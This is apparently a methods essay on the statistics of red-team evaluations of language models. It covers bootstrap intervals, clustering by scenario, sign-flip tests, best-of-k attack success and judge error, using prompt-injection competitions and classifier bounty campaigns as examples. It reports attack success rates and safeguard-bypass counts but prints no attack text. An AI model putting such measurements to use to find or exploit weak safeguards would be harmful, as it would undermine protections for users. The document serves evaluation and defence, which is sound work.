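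The effective number of failures for Opus 4.5 is probably smaller. After the competition, the organisers built a benchmark from up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, and it contains only 44 against Opus 4.5. The published failure rate of 0.5% is rounded, so the model could have failed anywhere from 54 to 66 times in the competition. If the organisers kept every successful attack up to the cap, the missing ones came from scenarios with more than nine. For any total in that range, the most even split across scenarios that leaves 44 after capping has a relative standard error between 36% and 40%, and an effective number of failures between six and eight.

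These figures assume that attempts were spread evenly over scenarios. If they were not, the squared relative standard error is approximately the squared difference between a scenario's share of the failures and its share of the attempts, summed over all scenarios. If the 13 failing scenarios had received 60% of the attempts, the minimum relative standard error would fall from 22% to 14%. Calculating the actual error requires the number of attempts and failures for each scenario, so an evaluation should publish these counts.

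MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, explain why even slight dependence matters. If every cluster has *M* observations and any two in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the true variance is 1 + (*M* − 1)ρ times the variance under independence. With about 324 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.5, a correlation of 0.006, too small to notice in a single pair of attempts, would triple the variance and raise the relative standard error from 13% to 22%. The effect is large because each scenario contains about 52,000 pairs of attempts, and the correlation in every pair adds to the variance.

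Dziemian and colleagues report an ASR of 4.82% for the 18 scenarios in which agents use tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would produce an interval this narrow. If the scenarios' failure rates had a standard deviation of only half their mean, resampling scenarios would give an interval of about ±1.1 percentage points instead of ±0.14.

### When a resample misses every failure

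The cluster bootstrap can also produce resamples without any failures. Each draw misses the failing scenarios with probability 1 − *c*/C, so all C draws miss them with probability (1 − *c*/C)^C:

| Failing scenarios | 10 scenarios in total | 37 in total | 100 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 36% | 37% |
| 2 | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

Resampling scenarios gives a percentile interval that starts at zero when three or fewer scenarios contain failures, regardless of the total number of failures. Resampling attempts independently has the same threshold, but it applies to the number of failures. If a system has 30 failures in two of 37 scenarios, resampling scenarios gives an interval that starts at zero. Resampling its attempts would practically never give a resample without failures, so that interval would start above zero.

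The cluster bootstrap also has poor coverage at small counts. Suppose that 4% of all scenarios of a certain kind are breakable and that testers try 37 scenarios of that kind. In 22% of such evaluations, none of the 37 is breakable and the cluster bootstrap returns an interval from 0 to 0. Its coverage therefore cannot exceed 78%, however many attempts testers make on each scenario. If no scenario fails, the exact binomial upper limit for the share of breakable scenarios is 9.5%. More attempts on the same 37 scenarios would not lower this limit.

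### Which unit to redraw

Each unit of resampling imitates a different repetition of the evaluation and leaves out a different source of dependence:

| Unit | What a repetition would change | Dependence it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | every attempt, drawn independently from the same mixture | all of it |
| Attack | the attack texts, with all runs of a text kept together | shared scenarios and attackers |
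| Scenario | the tasks and target behaviours | attackers and texts that recur across scenarios |
| Participant | the crowd of attackers | scenarios that are easy for everyone |

If a claim is only about these 37 scenarios, an evaluator can keep them fixed and resample the attempts within each one. For Opus 4.5 this again gives a relative standard error of about 13%, which is correct if attempts within a scenario are independent. A claim about how the model handles prompt injection in general needs the wider interval, because a new evaluation would use other scenarios.

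The competition data show that attempts within a scenario aren't independent either. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so slightly reworded copies remain. When they searched the benchmark for near-identical texts, the largest group had 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one participant. Resampling scenarios treats these as 21 separate pieces of evidence, although they come from one person's idea.

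Participants and scenarios are crossed, because one person attacks many scenarios and one scenario attracts many people. A bootstrap that resamples only one of them therefore misses the dependence that comes from the other. A standard approximation adds the two variances and subtracts the variance from resampling attempts, because both already include it. If the relative standard error were 22% from resampling scenarios, 20% from participants and 13% from attempts, the combined standard error would be √(0.22² + 0.20² − 0.13²), or 27%. If the dataset has identifiers for only one kind of cluster, the evaluator can still say which dependence the interval leaves out.

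The attack text is a useful unit to resample only if testers run each text several times. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model because there were so many attacks, and they name this as a limitation. When they reran successful attacks against the models they had originally beaten, many failed. Even for the more robust models, the share that worked again was only somewhere above 50%. They would prefer to run each attack several times and bootstrap the aggregated results.

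### Two-level resampling

A two-level, or hierarchical, bootstrap copies the whole structure of the data by drawing scenarios with replacement and then drawing attempts with replacement within each drawn scenario. It usually makes intervals too wide.

Indeed's simulation study compared it with alternatives for a language model that answers each of 200 questions five times. The true accuracy was 70%, and the questions served as clusters:

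| Method | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Draw questions, keep all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Draw questions, then redraw five answers | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Draw questions, then pick one answer | 100% | 12.7 |
| Reduce each question to its most common answer, then draw questions | 0% | 8.9 |

The observed results for each question already include the random variation in its five answers. Resampling whole questions therefore captures the variation both between and within questions, and resampling the answers as well counts the within-question variation twice. For Opus 4.5, also resampling attempts within scenarios would raise the relative standard error from at least 22% to at least 26%.

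The zero in the last row has a different cause. The method estimates the accuracy of a majority vote over five answers, which is higher than the accuracy of a single answer. Red-team evaluations have the same problem when they reduce each scenario to whether any attempt broke it. The share of scenarios broken at least once is a legitimate quantity, but it isn't the failure rate per attempt.

Indeed used 100 to 400 clusters and a common outcome, so the good coverage of the cluster bootstrap does not carry over to data in which only a few of 37 scenarios are breakable. The ranking of the methods should carry over better, because double counting occurs at any failure rate.

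### Pairing across systems

When two systems face the same scenarios, the bootstrap should resample scenarios and keep both systems' results for each one drawn. A scenario in which both systems fail easily then raises both failure rates in the same resample, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. Drawing scenarios separately for each system removes this cancellation and usually widens the interval for the difference.

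To see how clustering affects a comparison, suppose that the 500 attempts on each system in the example with 2 and 9 failures were ten attempts on each of 50 scenarios. The scenario-level sign-flip test swaps the systems' results for a whole scenario at a time. If the eleven failures lie in eleven different scenarios, its p-value is 0.065, the same as for eleven discordant pairs.

Now suppose that system A's two failures are both in one scenario, and that system B has three failures in that scenario and three in each of two others. The systems differ in only these three scenarios, and system A does better in all of them, so the p-value is 2^(1−3), or 0.25. In the paired cluster bootstrap, 4.5% of resamples contain none of these scenarios, so the interval includes zero. Resampling attempts instead would give an interval that excludes zero, because the failure counts are still 2 and 9. A result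 can be significant at the 0.05 level only if the systems differ in at least six scenarios, however many attempts and failures each scenario contains.

Pairing by attack text is stricter, but it requires a set of texts that doesn't favour any model. The organisers reran the 2,679 attacks in their benchmark on all 13 models, and Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of them. However, 344 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus 4.5, so a sign-flip test on the two models' paired results would be biased against Gemini.

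### Methods for few clusters

A bootstrap of C clusters underestimates the variance of an average by a factor of (C − 1)/C. This makes the standard error about 1% too small for 37 scenarios, which is harmless, but 6% too small for the competition's eight computer-use scenarios. In work by Field and Welsh, the cluster bootstrap also consistently underestimated the variance when there were few clusters. Opus 4.5 had a higher ASR in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%), whereas tool use had the higher ASR across all models combined. With only eight computer-use scenarios, a single scenario in which Opus 4.5 was unusually vulnerable could produce that reversal.

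For regression models, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including the restricted wild cluster bootstrap in most analyses. This method fits the model under the null hypothesis and keeps the residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted values. To create each artificial data set, it flips the signs of all the residuals in a cluster or leaves them all unchanged, with equal probability, and adds them to the fitted values. It then refits the model to that data set. Every resample includes every cluster, so none can omit the failing scenarios.

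This method does not add information that the clusters lack. In a paired comparison of scenario averages, the average difference is zero under the null hypothesis, so the residuals are the differences themselves. Flipping their signs is exactly the scenario-level sign-flip test, so the minimum of six differing scenarios still applies. For more general settings, *Randomization Inference* (2024) identifies only one analysis of the method with a small, fixed number of clusters, by Canay and colleagues. That analysis requires rather restrictive conditions on how similar the clusters are in their covariates. When two AI systems are compared, the system that an attempt targets is one of these covariates. If participants choose targets freely, the mix of targets differs between scenarios, so the conditions are unlikely to hold.

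In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a model with variation between tasks had the right coverage at all sizes, which suggests such a model as another option. When few scenarios are breakable, however, its result depends heavily on the distribution it assumes for the scenarios' failure rates. The same problem arises when evaluators estimate how many scenarios break under repeated attack.

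### Success within *k* tries

Attackers can try more than once, so many evaluations report the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and the system's failure rate per attempt in a scenario is θ, this probability is 1 − (1 − θ)^*k* for that scenario. The figure for the whole evaluation is the average over scenarios.

The order of the calculation matters. An evaluator who first averages the failure rates and then applies the formula assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. The next table spreads Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% over 37 scenarios in three ways:

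| How the failures are spread | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios fail at 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 13 fail at 1.4%, the rest never | 0.5% | 4.7% | 27% | 35% |
| One fails at 18.5%, the rest never | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

One highly vulnerable scenario can account for most of the failure rate per attempt yet hardly affect the rate of success within 1,000 tries, which mainly depends on how many scenarios can be broken at all. Two systems can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three programming problems. One method solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and another with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%. On one try, the first method averages 53% and the second 13%. The paper estimates that the second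 method overtakes the first at roughly 20 tries, but an exact calculation puts it ahead from the eleventh try onward.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's responses are, can strongly affect this spread. In their test of 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. Two configurations with the same single-attempt ASR can therefore respond differently to repeated attacks. An ASR for one try and an ASR for the best of many tries also estimate different quantities, so an interval around their difference has no useful meaning.

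Estimating the figure for one scenario takes some care as well. Suppose that testers make *n* attempts and see *x* failures. Putting the observed rate *x*/*n* into the formula gives too low a value on average, because the formula is curved. With a true rate of 1%, 100 tries succeed at least once 63% of the time, but the average estimate from 100 attempts is only 47%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced an unbiased alternative:

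1 − C(*n* − *x*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

The estimator is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts, chosen from the *n* without replacement, that contain at least one failure. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies the same estimator to attacks. The estimator needs at least *k* attempts per scenario, all of them independent. In a competition, people revise an attack until it works, so the order of attempts matters and the estimator no longer gives the chance that a new attacker succeeds within *k* tries.

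To compute an interval, an evaluator can resample whole scenarios and average their estimates in each resample. Redrawing the attempts within scenarios would bias the estimates. If a scenario has one failure in 100 attempts and *k* is 100, the estimate is 100%. But 37% of redrawn sets of attempts contain no failure and give an estimate of zero, so the resampled estimates average only 63%.

### Extrapolating to more tries

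Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, address the case in which *k* is larger than the number of attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the failure rates of the scenarios follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. It estimates both parameters from the failure counts by maximum likelihood. For large *k*, the share of scenarios that survive *k* tries is then approximately

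[Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*)] × *k*^(−*a*),

where Γ is the gamma function. The scenarios that survive are mostly those with failure rates below about 1/*k*, and the share of a beta distribution below 1/*k* shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−*a*). The preferred version starts from the observed share of survivors after *n* tries and multiplies it by (*n*/*k*)^*a*, so it does not need *b*.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the formula that uses the observed rates. The largest error was about 6 points, for randomly altered text against GPT-4.1-mini, where the true value was 88.6%. Against that model, randomly altered text was less successful than a trained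 attacker on a single attempt but more successful by 15 attempts.

The method also works when requests receive unequal numbers of attempts, but with larger errors. Microsoft's page on the paper describes a software package that takes the successes and attempts for each request and returns a prediction with an interval. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model to only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

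When *a* is small, the survivors decline slowly, so reaching a high success rate takes many more tries. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formula for the required number of tries contains the exponent 1/*a*, which grows as *a* shrinks.

Their results are of little use for systems with rare failures, because between 72% and 100% of requests succeeded within 1,000 tries in every setting. For Opus 4.5, a beta distribution with *a* near 0.19 matches both the 0.5% failure rate and the 13 failing scenarios, again assuming that attempts were spread evenly across scenarios. It predicts that ten times as many attempts per scenario would raise the share of broken scenarios from 35% to about 58%. A model in which the other 24 scenarios are unbreakable matches the same two figures but predicts no increase. The data cannot distinguish the two models, because they differ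 in how they treat the scenarios with no observed failures.

Other work on repeated sampling gives reasons for caution about the beta distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) could not fit a single beta distribution to its data and had to add a group of behaviours that never fail. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power-law decline and uses an exponent that can change with the number of tries.

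SABER's interval needs a correction when failures are few, because it includes the uncertainty in *a* but treats the observed share of requests that succeeded within *n* tries as exact. If eight of 159 requests had succeeded within 100 tries, that share would have a relative standard error of about 34%. Resampling whole requests and repeating the whole calculation would include both sources of uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the choice of the beta distribution.

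### What no resampling scheme repairs

Participants in the competition switched freely between models and scenarios, so each model faced a different mixture of attempts. Suppose two systems are equally robust, each with a failure rate of 5% in an easy scenario and 0.1% in a hard one. If 20% of the attempts on one system and 60% of those on the other target the easy scenario, their ASRs are 1.1% and 3.0%. Resampling attempts reproduces this gap, and with enough attempts the confidence interval for the difference will exclude zero. Giving every scenario equal weight removes this distortion, since both systems then average 2.55%, but it cannot adjust for who attacked which system or how hard they tried.

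As a precaution, the organisers hid the models' names, gave each participant a different set of aliases and made the default choice of model effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the ASR showed no clear relation to the number of attackers. This is decent evidence against a large imbalance in attention between models. But the number of attackers does not measure their skill or persistence, and a random default has little effect once people can switch models. A permutation test that shuffles participants would be well justified if a future competition assigned participants to models at random and kept them there.

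Adaptation is harder to handle because later attempts depend on what people happened to discover earlier. Participants saw how the agent responded to each attempt, and could adjust an attack that worked on one model for use on another. Resampling participants captures part of this dependence, because about 37% of resamples leave out the person behind the 63 near-identical attacks. But those resamples still include that person's influence on others, and no resample can add an attacker who finds a method that none of the 464 participants tried.

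## What published red-team evaluations report, and what their counts support

Four recent papers on AI safety and reliability show how evaluators choose *B*, decide what to resample and handle small counts. They are examples, not a representative survey. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tests whether short, well-timed instructions make AI agents more reliable. It is not a red-team evaluation, but its small counts raise the same problems. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models write safer code when shown security tests. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measures how often three prompt-injection detectors miss attacks. The fourth is Young's study of guardrail models.

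| Study | Unit resampled | Number of units | *B* for intervals | How it compares systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Jain | task | 14 in the main comparison | 10,000 | sign-flip test with 100,000 random flips |
| Liang and colleagues | task | 9 or 11 per benchmark | 10,000 | exact sign-flip test |
| Biswas | attack | 60 to 396 per type of attack | 1,000 | overlap of intervals |
| Young | prompt | 1,445 | 10,000 | McNemar's test |

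Only the third row uses so few resamples (1,000) that the random seed could matter much. The number of units limits the conclusions far more than the number of resamples does.

### Many attempts on few tasks

In the comparison that Agarwal and Jain named in advance as their primary one, agents with targeted instructions passed 17 of 28 attempts, while agents that received generic text at the same moments passed 10 of 28. The difference is 25.0 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval from 7.1 to 46.4 and a sign-flip p-value of 0.061. The interval excludes zero, but the p-value is above the 0.05 cut-off. Agarwal and Jain report both results, not just the more favourable one.

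The p-value is close to 0.0625, the value for five differing tasks that all favour the same side. The comparison with agents that received no intervention shows a smaller difference, 21.4 points, but also a smaller p-value of 0.032, close to the 0.031 that six differing tasks on the same side would give. If these are the actual patterns, the second p-value is lower because one more task favoured the same side, even though the average difference was smaller.

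Fourteen tasks allow only 2¹⁴, or 16,384, patterns of signs. Testing all of them would have taken less computation than 100,000 random flips and left no Monte Carlo error. Agarwal and Jain used every pattern for two smaller experiments with seven tasks each. In one, passes rose from 7 to 19 out of 21, but the p-value was 0.063 because only five tasks changed.

Liang and colleagues collected 2,705 runs on 31 tasks. In 465 comparisons that started from the same program, structured feedback from failed tests turned 80 unsuccessful programs into ones that passed all hidden tests, and never turned a passing program into an unsuccessful one. A sign-flip test that treated these 80 changes as independent would give a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴. But the runs repeat the same tasks with several models, so they tested differences between task averages within each benchmark. No comparison was significant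 in this analysis, and the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.125.

Liang and colleagues use the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If six tasks all favour one method, the p-value is 0.031 before correction and 0.125 in a family of four comparisons. With 9 or 11 tasks per benchmark, nearly all of them would have to favour the same method for a result to remain significant in a large family. Liang and colleagues therefore emphasise effect sizes and do not claim that one kind of feedback is best.

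### Rules for small counts

Biswas reports a miss rate and a severity for each detector and type of attack. The miss rate is the share of attacks that the detector lets through. Severity is the detector's average confidence that a missed attack was harmless. Biswas omits severity when there are fewer than ten misses, to avoid averaging over too few events.

The miss rate has no such rule, although it is the more uncertain quantity here. One detector missed 4 of 396 jailbreak prompts, a reported rate of 1.0% with a bootstrap interval from 0.3% to 2.0%. The Clopper-Pearson interval extends to 2.6%. Every severity Biswas reported was between 0.99 and 1.00, so even an average over four misses would probably have been close to the others.

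The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the detector's threshold. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, so about four prompts determined it. The bootstrap resamples only the attacks and keeps the threshold fixed. A different set of harmless prompts could have moved the threshold and changed the miss rate.

A later analysis in the same paper uses 20,000 resamples on even smaller counts. Biswas ran 210 injections against live models to see whether the detectors at least caught the ones that succeeded. The smallest detector caught 11, of which three succeeded against one of the models. The bootstrap interval for this share runs from 0% to 55%, and the exact interval from 6% to 61%. Because the intervals overlap, Biswas argues that the detectors don't selectively stop successful attacks. With only 11 caught attacks, the intervals would have overlapped unless the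 selectivity had been extreme. The argument is stronger for the two larger detectors, which caught 67 and 93 injections, but it still doesn't establish that there is no selectivity.

Young mistakenly trusts the percentile bootstrap for proportions near 0 and 1. This matters more for single attack categories, several of which contain just ten prompts. If a guardrail classified all ten correctly, the bootstrap interval would run from 100% to 100%, while the lower limit of the exact interval would be 69%.

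Park, Park and colleagues (2026) are more careful with small counts in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They tried three attacks on four models, with 60 harmful prompts for each combination. Two combinations had only three successes each, and they warn that the bootstrap intervals for these are wide. One of the two still has a permutation p-value below 0.001.

The p-value can be this small because the test uses a continuous score, calculated from the model's word probabilities, instead of a yes/no outcome. If the test shuffles the labels "succeeded" and "failed", it can place three successes among 60 responses in 34,220 ways, and nearly every way gives a different result, so the smallest possible p-value is far below the usual cut-offs. But the average score of the successful attacks is based on only three responses, and three other successes might have given a quite different average.

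### No failures in 129 browser scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is the source of The Decoder's report of no failures in 129 browser scenarios. The bootstrap interval is again 0% to 0%, but the exact two-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.8%, or roughly one scenario in 35. The one-sided limit is 2.3%.

The zero applies to the model with its safeguards. In products such as Claude Cowork, Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder reports that without these layers, the rate was 3.7% for Opus 5, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5.

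Both rates are probably shares of attempts. They can't be shares of the 129 scenarios, because one broken scenario would be 0.8% and two would be 1.6%, while four would be 3.1% and five 3.9%. Ten attempts per scenario would fit both rates, because 48 successes in 1,290 attempts is 3.7% and 12 is 0.93%.

For a claim about browser use in general, the sample is the 129 scenarios, so the upper limit on the failure rate with the safeguards on is 2.8%, even if there were 1,290 attempts. Treating all those attempts as independent would lower the limit to 0.29%. The 2.8% limit still assumes that the scenarios resemble a random selection of the situations that matter.

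The comparison between safeguards on and off could also depend on how the successes cluster. Under the ten-attempt assumption, the 48 successes must come from at least five scenarios. If exactly five scenarios broke without the safeguards and none broke with them, the scenario-level sign-flip p-value would be 0.063. If ten broke instead of five, it would be 0.002. The success rates are 0% and 3.7% in both cases, so judging the evidence requires the number of scenarios that broke.

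Sonnet 5's apparent advantage over Opus 5 without safeguards is uncertain for the same reason. If the failures were as concentrated as possible, with Opus 5's 48 in five scenarios and Sonnet 5's 12 in two others, the sign-flip p-value would be 0.22. If both models' failures were spread over many scenarios, the same rates could be strong evidence that Sonnet 5 is more robust.

Anthropic's earlier test of Opus 4.5 and other models had a similar structure. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, so if it used them all, the 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each rate came from about 22 to 32 environments. With improved safeguards, four models had rates between 1.4% and 2.4%. That is too few environments to reliably rank rates this close together.

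The benchmark results that Schneier on Security quotes cover a wider range. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT 5.6 Sol. The post gives no counts, which matters much more for some comparisons than for others. If each model had faced 100 independent scenarios, comparing 2 broken scenarios with 20 would give a Fisher p-value below 0.001. Distinguishing 2.0% from 2.6% with 80% power would take about 9,800 independent scenarios per model. Using the same scenarios for both models would reduce that number, and how much depends on how often the two models fail together.

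The GPT 5.6 Sol results also show how strongly attempts can cluster. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed in 38% of cases, nearly twice the reported 20.0%.

### How much a clean result proves

An upper limit lists the failure rates that remain plausible. A likelihood ratio measures how far the result should shift belief from one hypothesis to another. For a clean result, it is the probability of seeing no failures if the system never fails, divided by the same probability if it fails at rate *p*. The first probability is 1, so with N independent attempts the ratio is

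1/(1 − *p*)^N.

This is also a ceiling. Replacing "never fails" with any rate above zero lowers the numerator, so no rival hypothesis can gain more from a clean result. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, has 520 prompts. A clean run of 520 independent prompts would give:

| Failure rate under the alternative | Probability of no failures in 520 | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
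| 0.01% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 14 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 186 |

The run is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against 0.01%. If "never fails" and "fails 0.1% of the time" were equally likely beforehand, the run raises the probability of "never fails" to 63%. A likelihood ratio of ten against the 0.1% rate would require about 2,300 prompts without a failure. For the 129 browser scenarios, the likelihood ratio against a 1% failure rate is 3.7.

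More prompts help only if they could expose the weakness. Suppose an unsafe system has one hidden weakness, and there is a 20% chance that the test set contains no attack of the right kind. The system then passes at least 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is at most 5, even with a million prompts. Resampling the test set cannot reveal this limit, because every resample contains only kinds of attack already in the original.

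Another weakness of public prompt sets is that developers may have trained on them. Young found that the guardrail model Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of public benchmark prompts correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Young suggests contaminated training data as a cause, but the new prompts may also have been harder. In either case, finding no failures on public prompts would be weak evidence of how a system handles new attacks.

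### One vulnerability in 198,000 queries

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes red-team campaigns against four versions of an Anthropic defence that uses classifiers to stop a model from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants in a bounty programme searched for one strategy that would make the model answer eight target questions. A high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that obtains answers to more than five of these questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer.

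The last-generation version checks prompts and outputs separately, while the exchange classifier reads each output together with its prompt. In the two-stage cascade, a cheap classifier decides which exchanges a more expensive one should examine. The production version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activations. The intervals below are exact and treat vulnerabilities as independent events:

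| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The production version has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the four. But its interval contains the estimated rates of the other three.

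A direct comparison works like a test on two failure counts, with the odds adjusted because the campaigns differ in size. The last-generation and production versions had 14 vulnerabilities in total. If both were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of belonging to the production version, which received 198 of the 893 queries. The production version would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.30. The last-generation version's rate is 3.7 times the production version's, and the exact interval for this ratio is 0.56 to 157.

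The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade do not differ significantly from the last generation either, with p-values of 0.50 and 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues write that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, but their counts give a ratio of 2.1, with an interval from about 0.5 to 19. Pooling the three newer versions, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, still gives a p-value of 0.09 against the last generation.

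The production campaign was too small to produce a significant difference. Even if it had found no vulnerabilities, the p-value would have been 0.077. Reaching 0.05 would have taken about 228,000 queries with no vulnerabilities found. The counts suggest an improvement in all three newer versions, but they cannot establish it.

Bootstrapping the queries would make the evidence look stronger than it is. For the production version, the percentile interval runs from 0 to 15 vulnerabilities per million, and its upper end is about half the exact upper limit. For the last generation, the upper end would depend on the random seed, because almost exactly 2.5% of the ideal resamples contain 21 or more vulnerabilities. It would be 20 for about half of all seeds and 21 for the rest.

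### Effort as a denominator

A query is a doubtful unit of effort. The production campaign averaged about 114 queries per hour over an estimated 1,736 hours, so many queries must be small variations on one idea. Measured by time, the exact upper limit on the rate is one vulnerability per 310 hours of work. This may be easier to interpret than a rate per million queries, but it counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's.

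The denominator also depends on the system under test. To exclude people who used the programme for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%. That rate depends on the version under test, so the same queries could count towards the total for one version and not for another.

Discovery times are even harder to compare. The only vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this was the longest minimum time for any version. But the minimum of one discovery time will usually be longer than the minimum of 13. If discovery times for both versions followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 33 hours, the fastest of 13 would take about 2.5 hours on average, compared with 33 hours for a single discovery. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such measures depend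 heavily on the volume of testing, so they use vulnerabilities per query as their main measure.

The results also depend on who attacks. No participant in the bounty programme found a strategy that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An interval computed from the programme's results therefore describes what similar participants would find under similar rewards, and doesn't limit what other attackers can do.

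### When two attack success rates can be compared

All these p-values depend on the assumption that the campaigns measured the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are invalid whatever the sample size, either because the two ASRs estimate different quantities or because the measurements are poor indicators of what they are supposed to measure.

The first problem arises with the Constitutional Classifiers++ campaigns, which ran under different conditions. Before testing the two-stage and production versions, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their scoring rubrics. Queries no longer used up credits. The organisers also raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted money from partly successful strategies to universal ones. The protected model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the last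 generation to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production version. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the model matters little because the classifiers account for most of the robustness.

The changes do not all favour one version. Sample rubrics should help attackers and raise the count for the newer versions. Free queries may encourage people to send more queries per idea, which would lower the rate per query. Smaller rewards for partial success may discourage participants from submitting a strategy that answers six questions, even though that strategy would count as a high-risk vulnerability. Nobody can correct for these effects without knowing their size. A better design would run both versions at the same time, with the same questions and rewards, and assign participants to them at random.

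The second problem often comes from the judge, and it is worse when failures are rare. In the example with 2 and 9 failures, suppose the true rates are 0.4% and 1.8%, and the judge misses 10% of real failures and wrongly reports 1% of resisted attempts as failures. The expected ASRs are then 1.4% and 2.6%, so system B's rate appears 1.9 times as high as system A's instead of 4.5 times. Five of the roughly seven failures the judge would report for system A would be false.

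The ranking can reverse if the judge makes different errors on different systems. With 2% false reports on system A and 0.2% on system B, perhaps because system A writes longer refusals, the expected ASRs are 2.4% and 1.8%. As attempts accumulate, a bootstrap of the judge's verdicts would give a narrower interval around the wrong difference. When the judge reports few failures, people can check each one by hand. This removes false reports but doesn't find missed failures, so the evaluator also needs to check a random sample of the attempts the judge marked as resisted.

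### Replaying stored attacks

If an evaluation produces too few failures, a simple way to get more is to collect attacks that are likely to work and run them against each new system. Cunningham and colleagues did this with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming. Their best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, which would be roughly 100 successes if every exchange counted. That is a far better basis for comparing classifiers than one or two vulnerabilities, especially since each classifier is run on the same exchanges and the results are therefore paired.

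A drawback of reusing stored exchanges is that the attacks no longer adapt, whereas a person attacking a new classifier looks for its particular weaknesses. The evaluator should compute a confidence interval by resampling the people who wrote the attacks.

Tuning on the attacks used for testing adds a further bias. Cunningham and colleagues combined two classifiers using the weights that minimised the ASR on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well for the best combination, so the bias there is probably small. An interval that keeps the chosen weights fixed still leaves out the effect of choosing them. To include it, the evaluator would have to repeat the tuning in every resample and test each tuned combination on the attacks left out of that resample.

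### Sampling promising attacks more often

Replaying attacks measures success on a selected set, so it does not directly measure how often ordinary attacks succeed. To estimate that rate, an evaluator can oversample promising attacks and then correct for the oversampling.

Suppose that system A's true failure rate is 0.4% over some defined population of attacks. A cheap screening model marks 5% of the population as promising, and these contain three quarters of the attacks that work. The failure rate is then 6% among promising attacks and about 0.1% among the rest. The evaluator spends 250 attempts on each group and estimates the overall rate as

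0.05 × (failure rate among promising attacks) + 0.95 × (failure rate among the rest).

This design produces about 15 failures on average, compared with two from 500 ordinary attempts. The relative standard error falls from 71% to 52%, whereas 15 independent failures of equal weight would give about 26%. Most of the remaining error comes from the unpromising group, where each failure adds 0.38 percentage points to the estimate, against 0.02 in the promising group. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide to precision when failures have different weights.

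If the screen found 99% of the working attacks instead, the relative standard error would be 23%. The benefit depends on how many working attacks the screen misses, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance.

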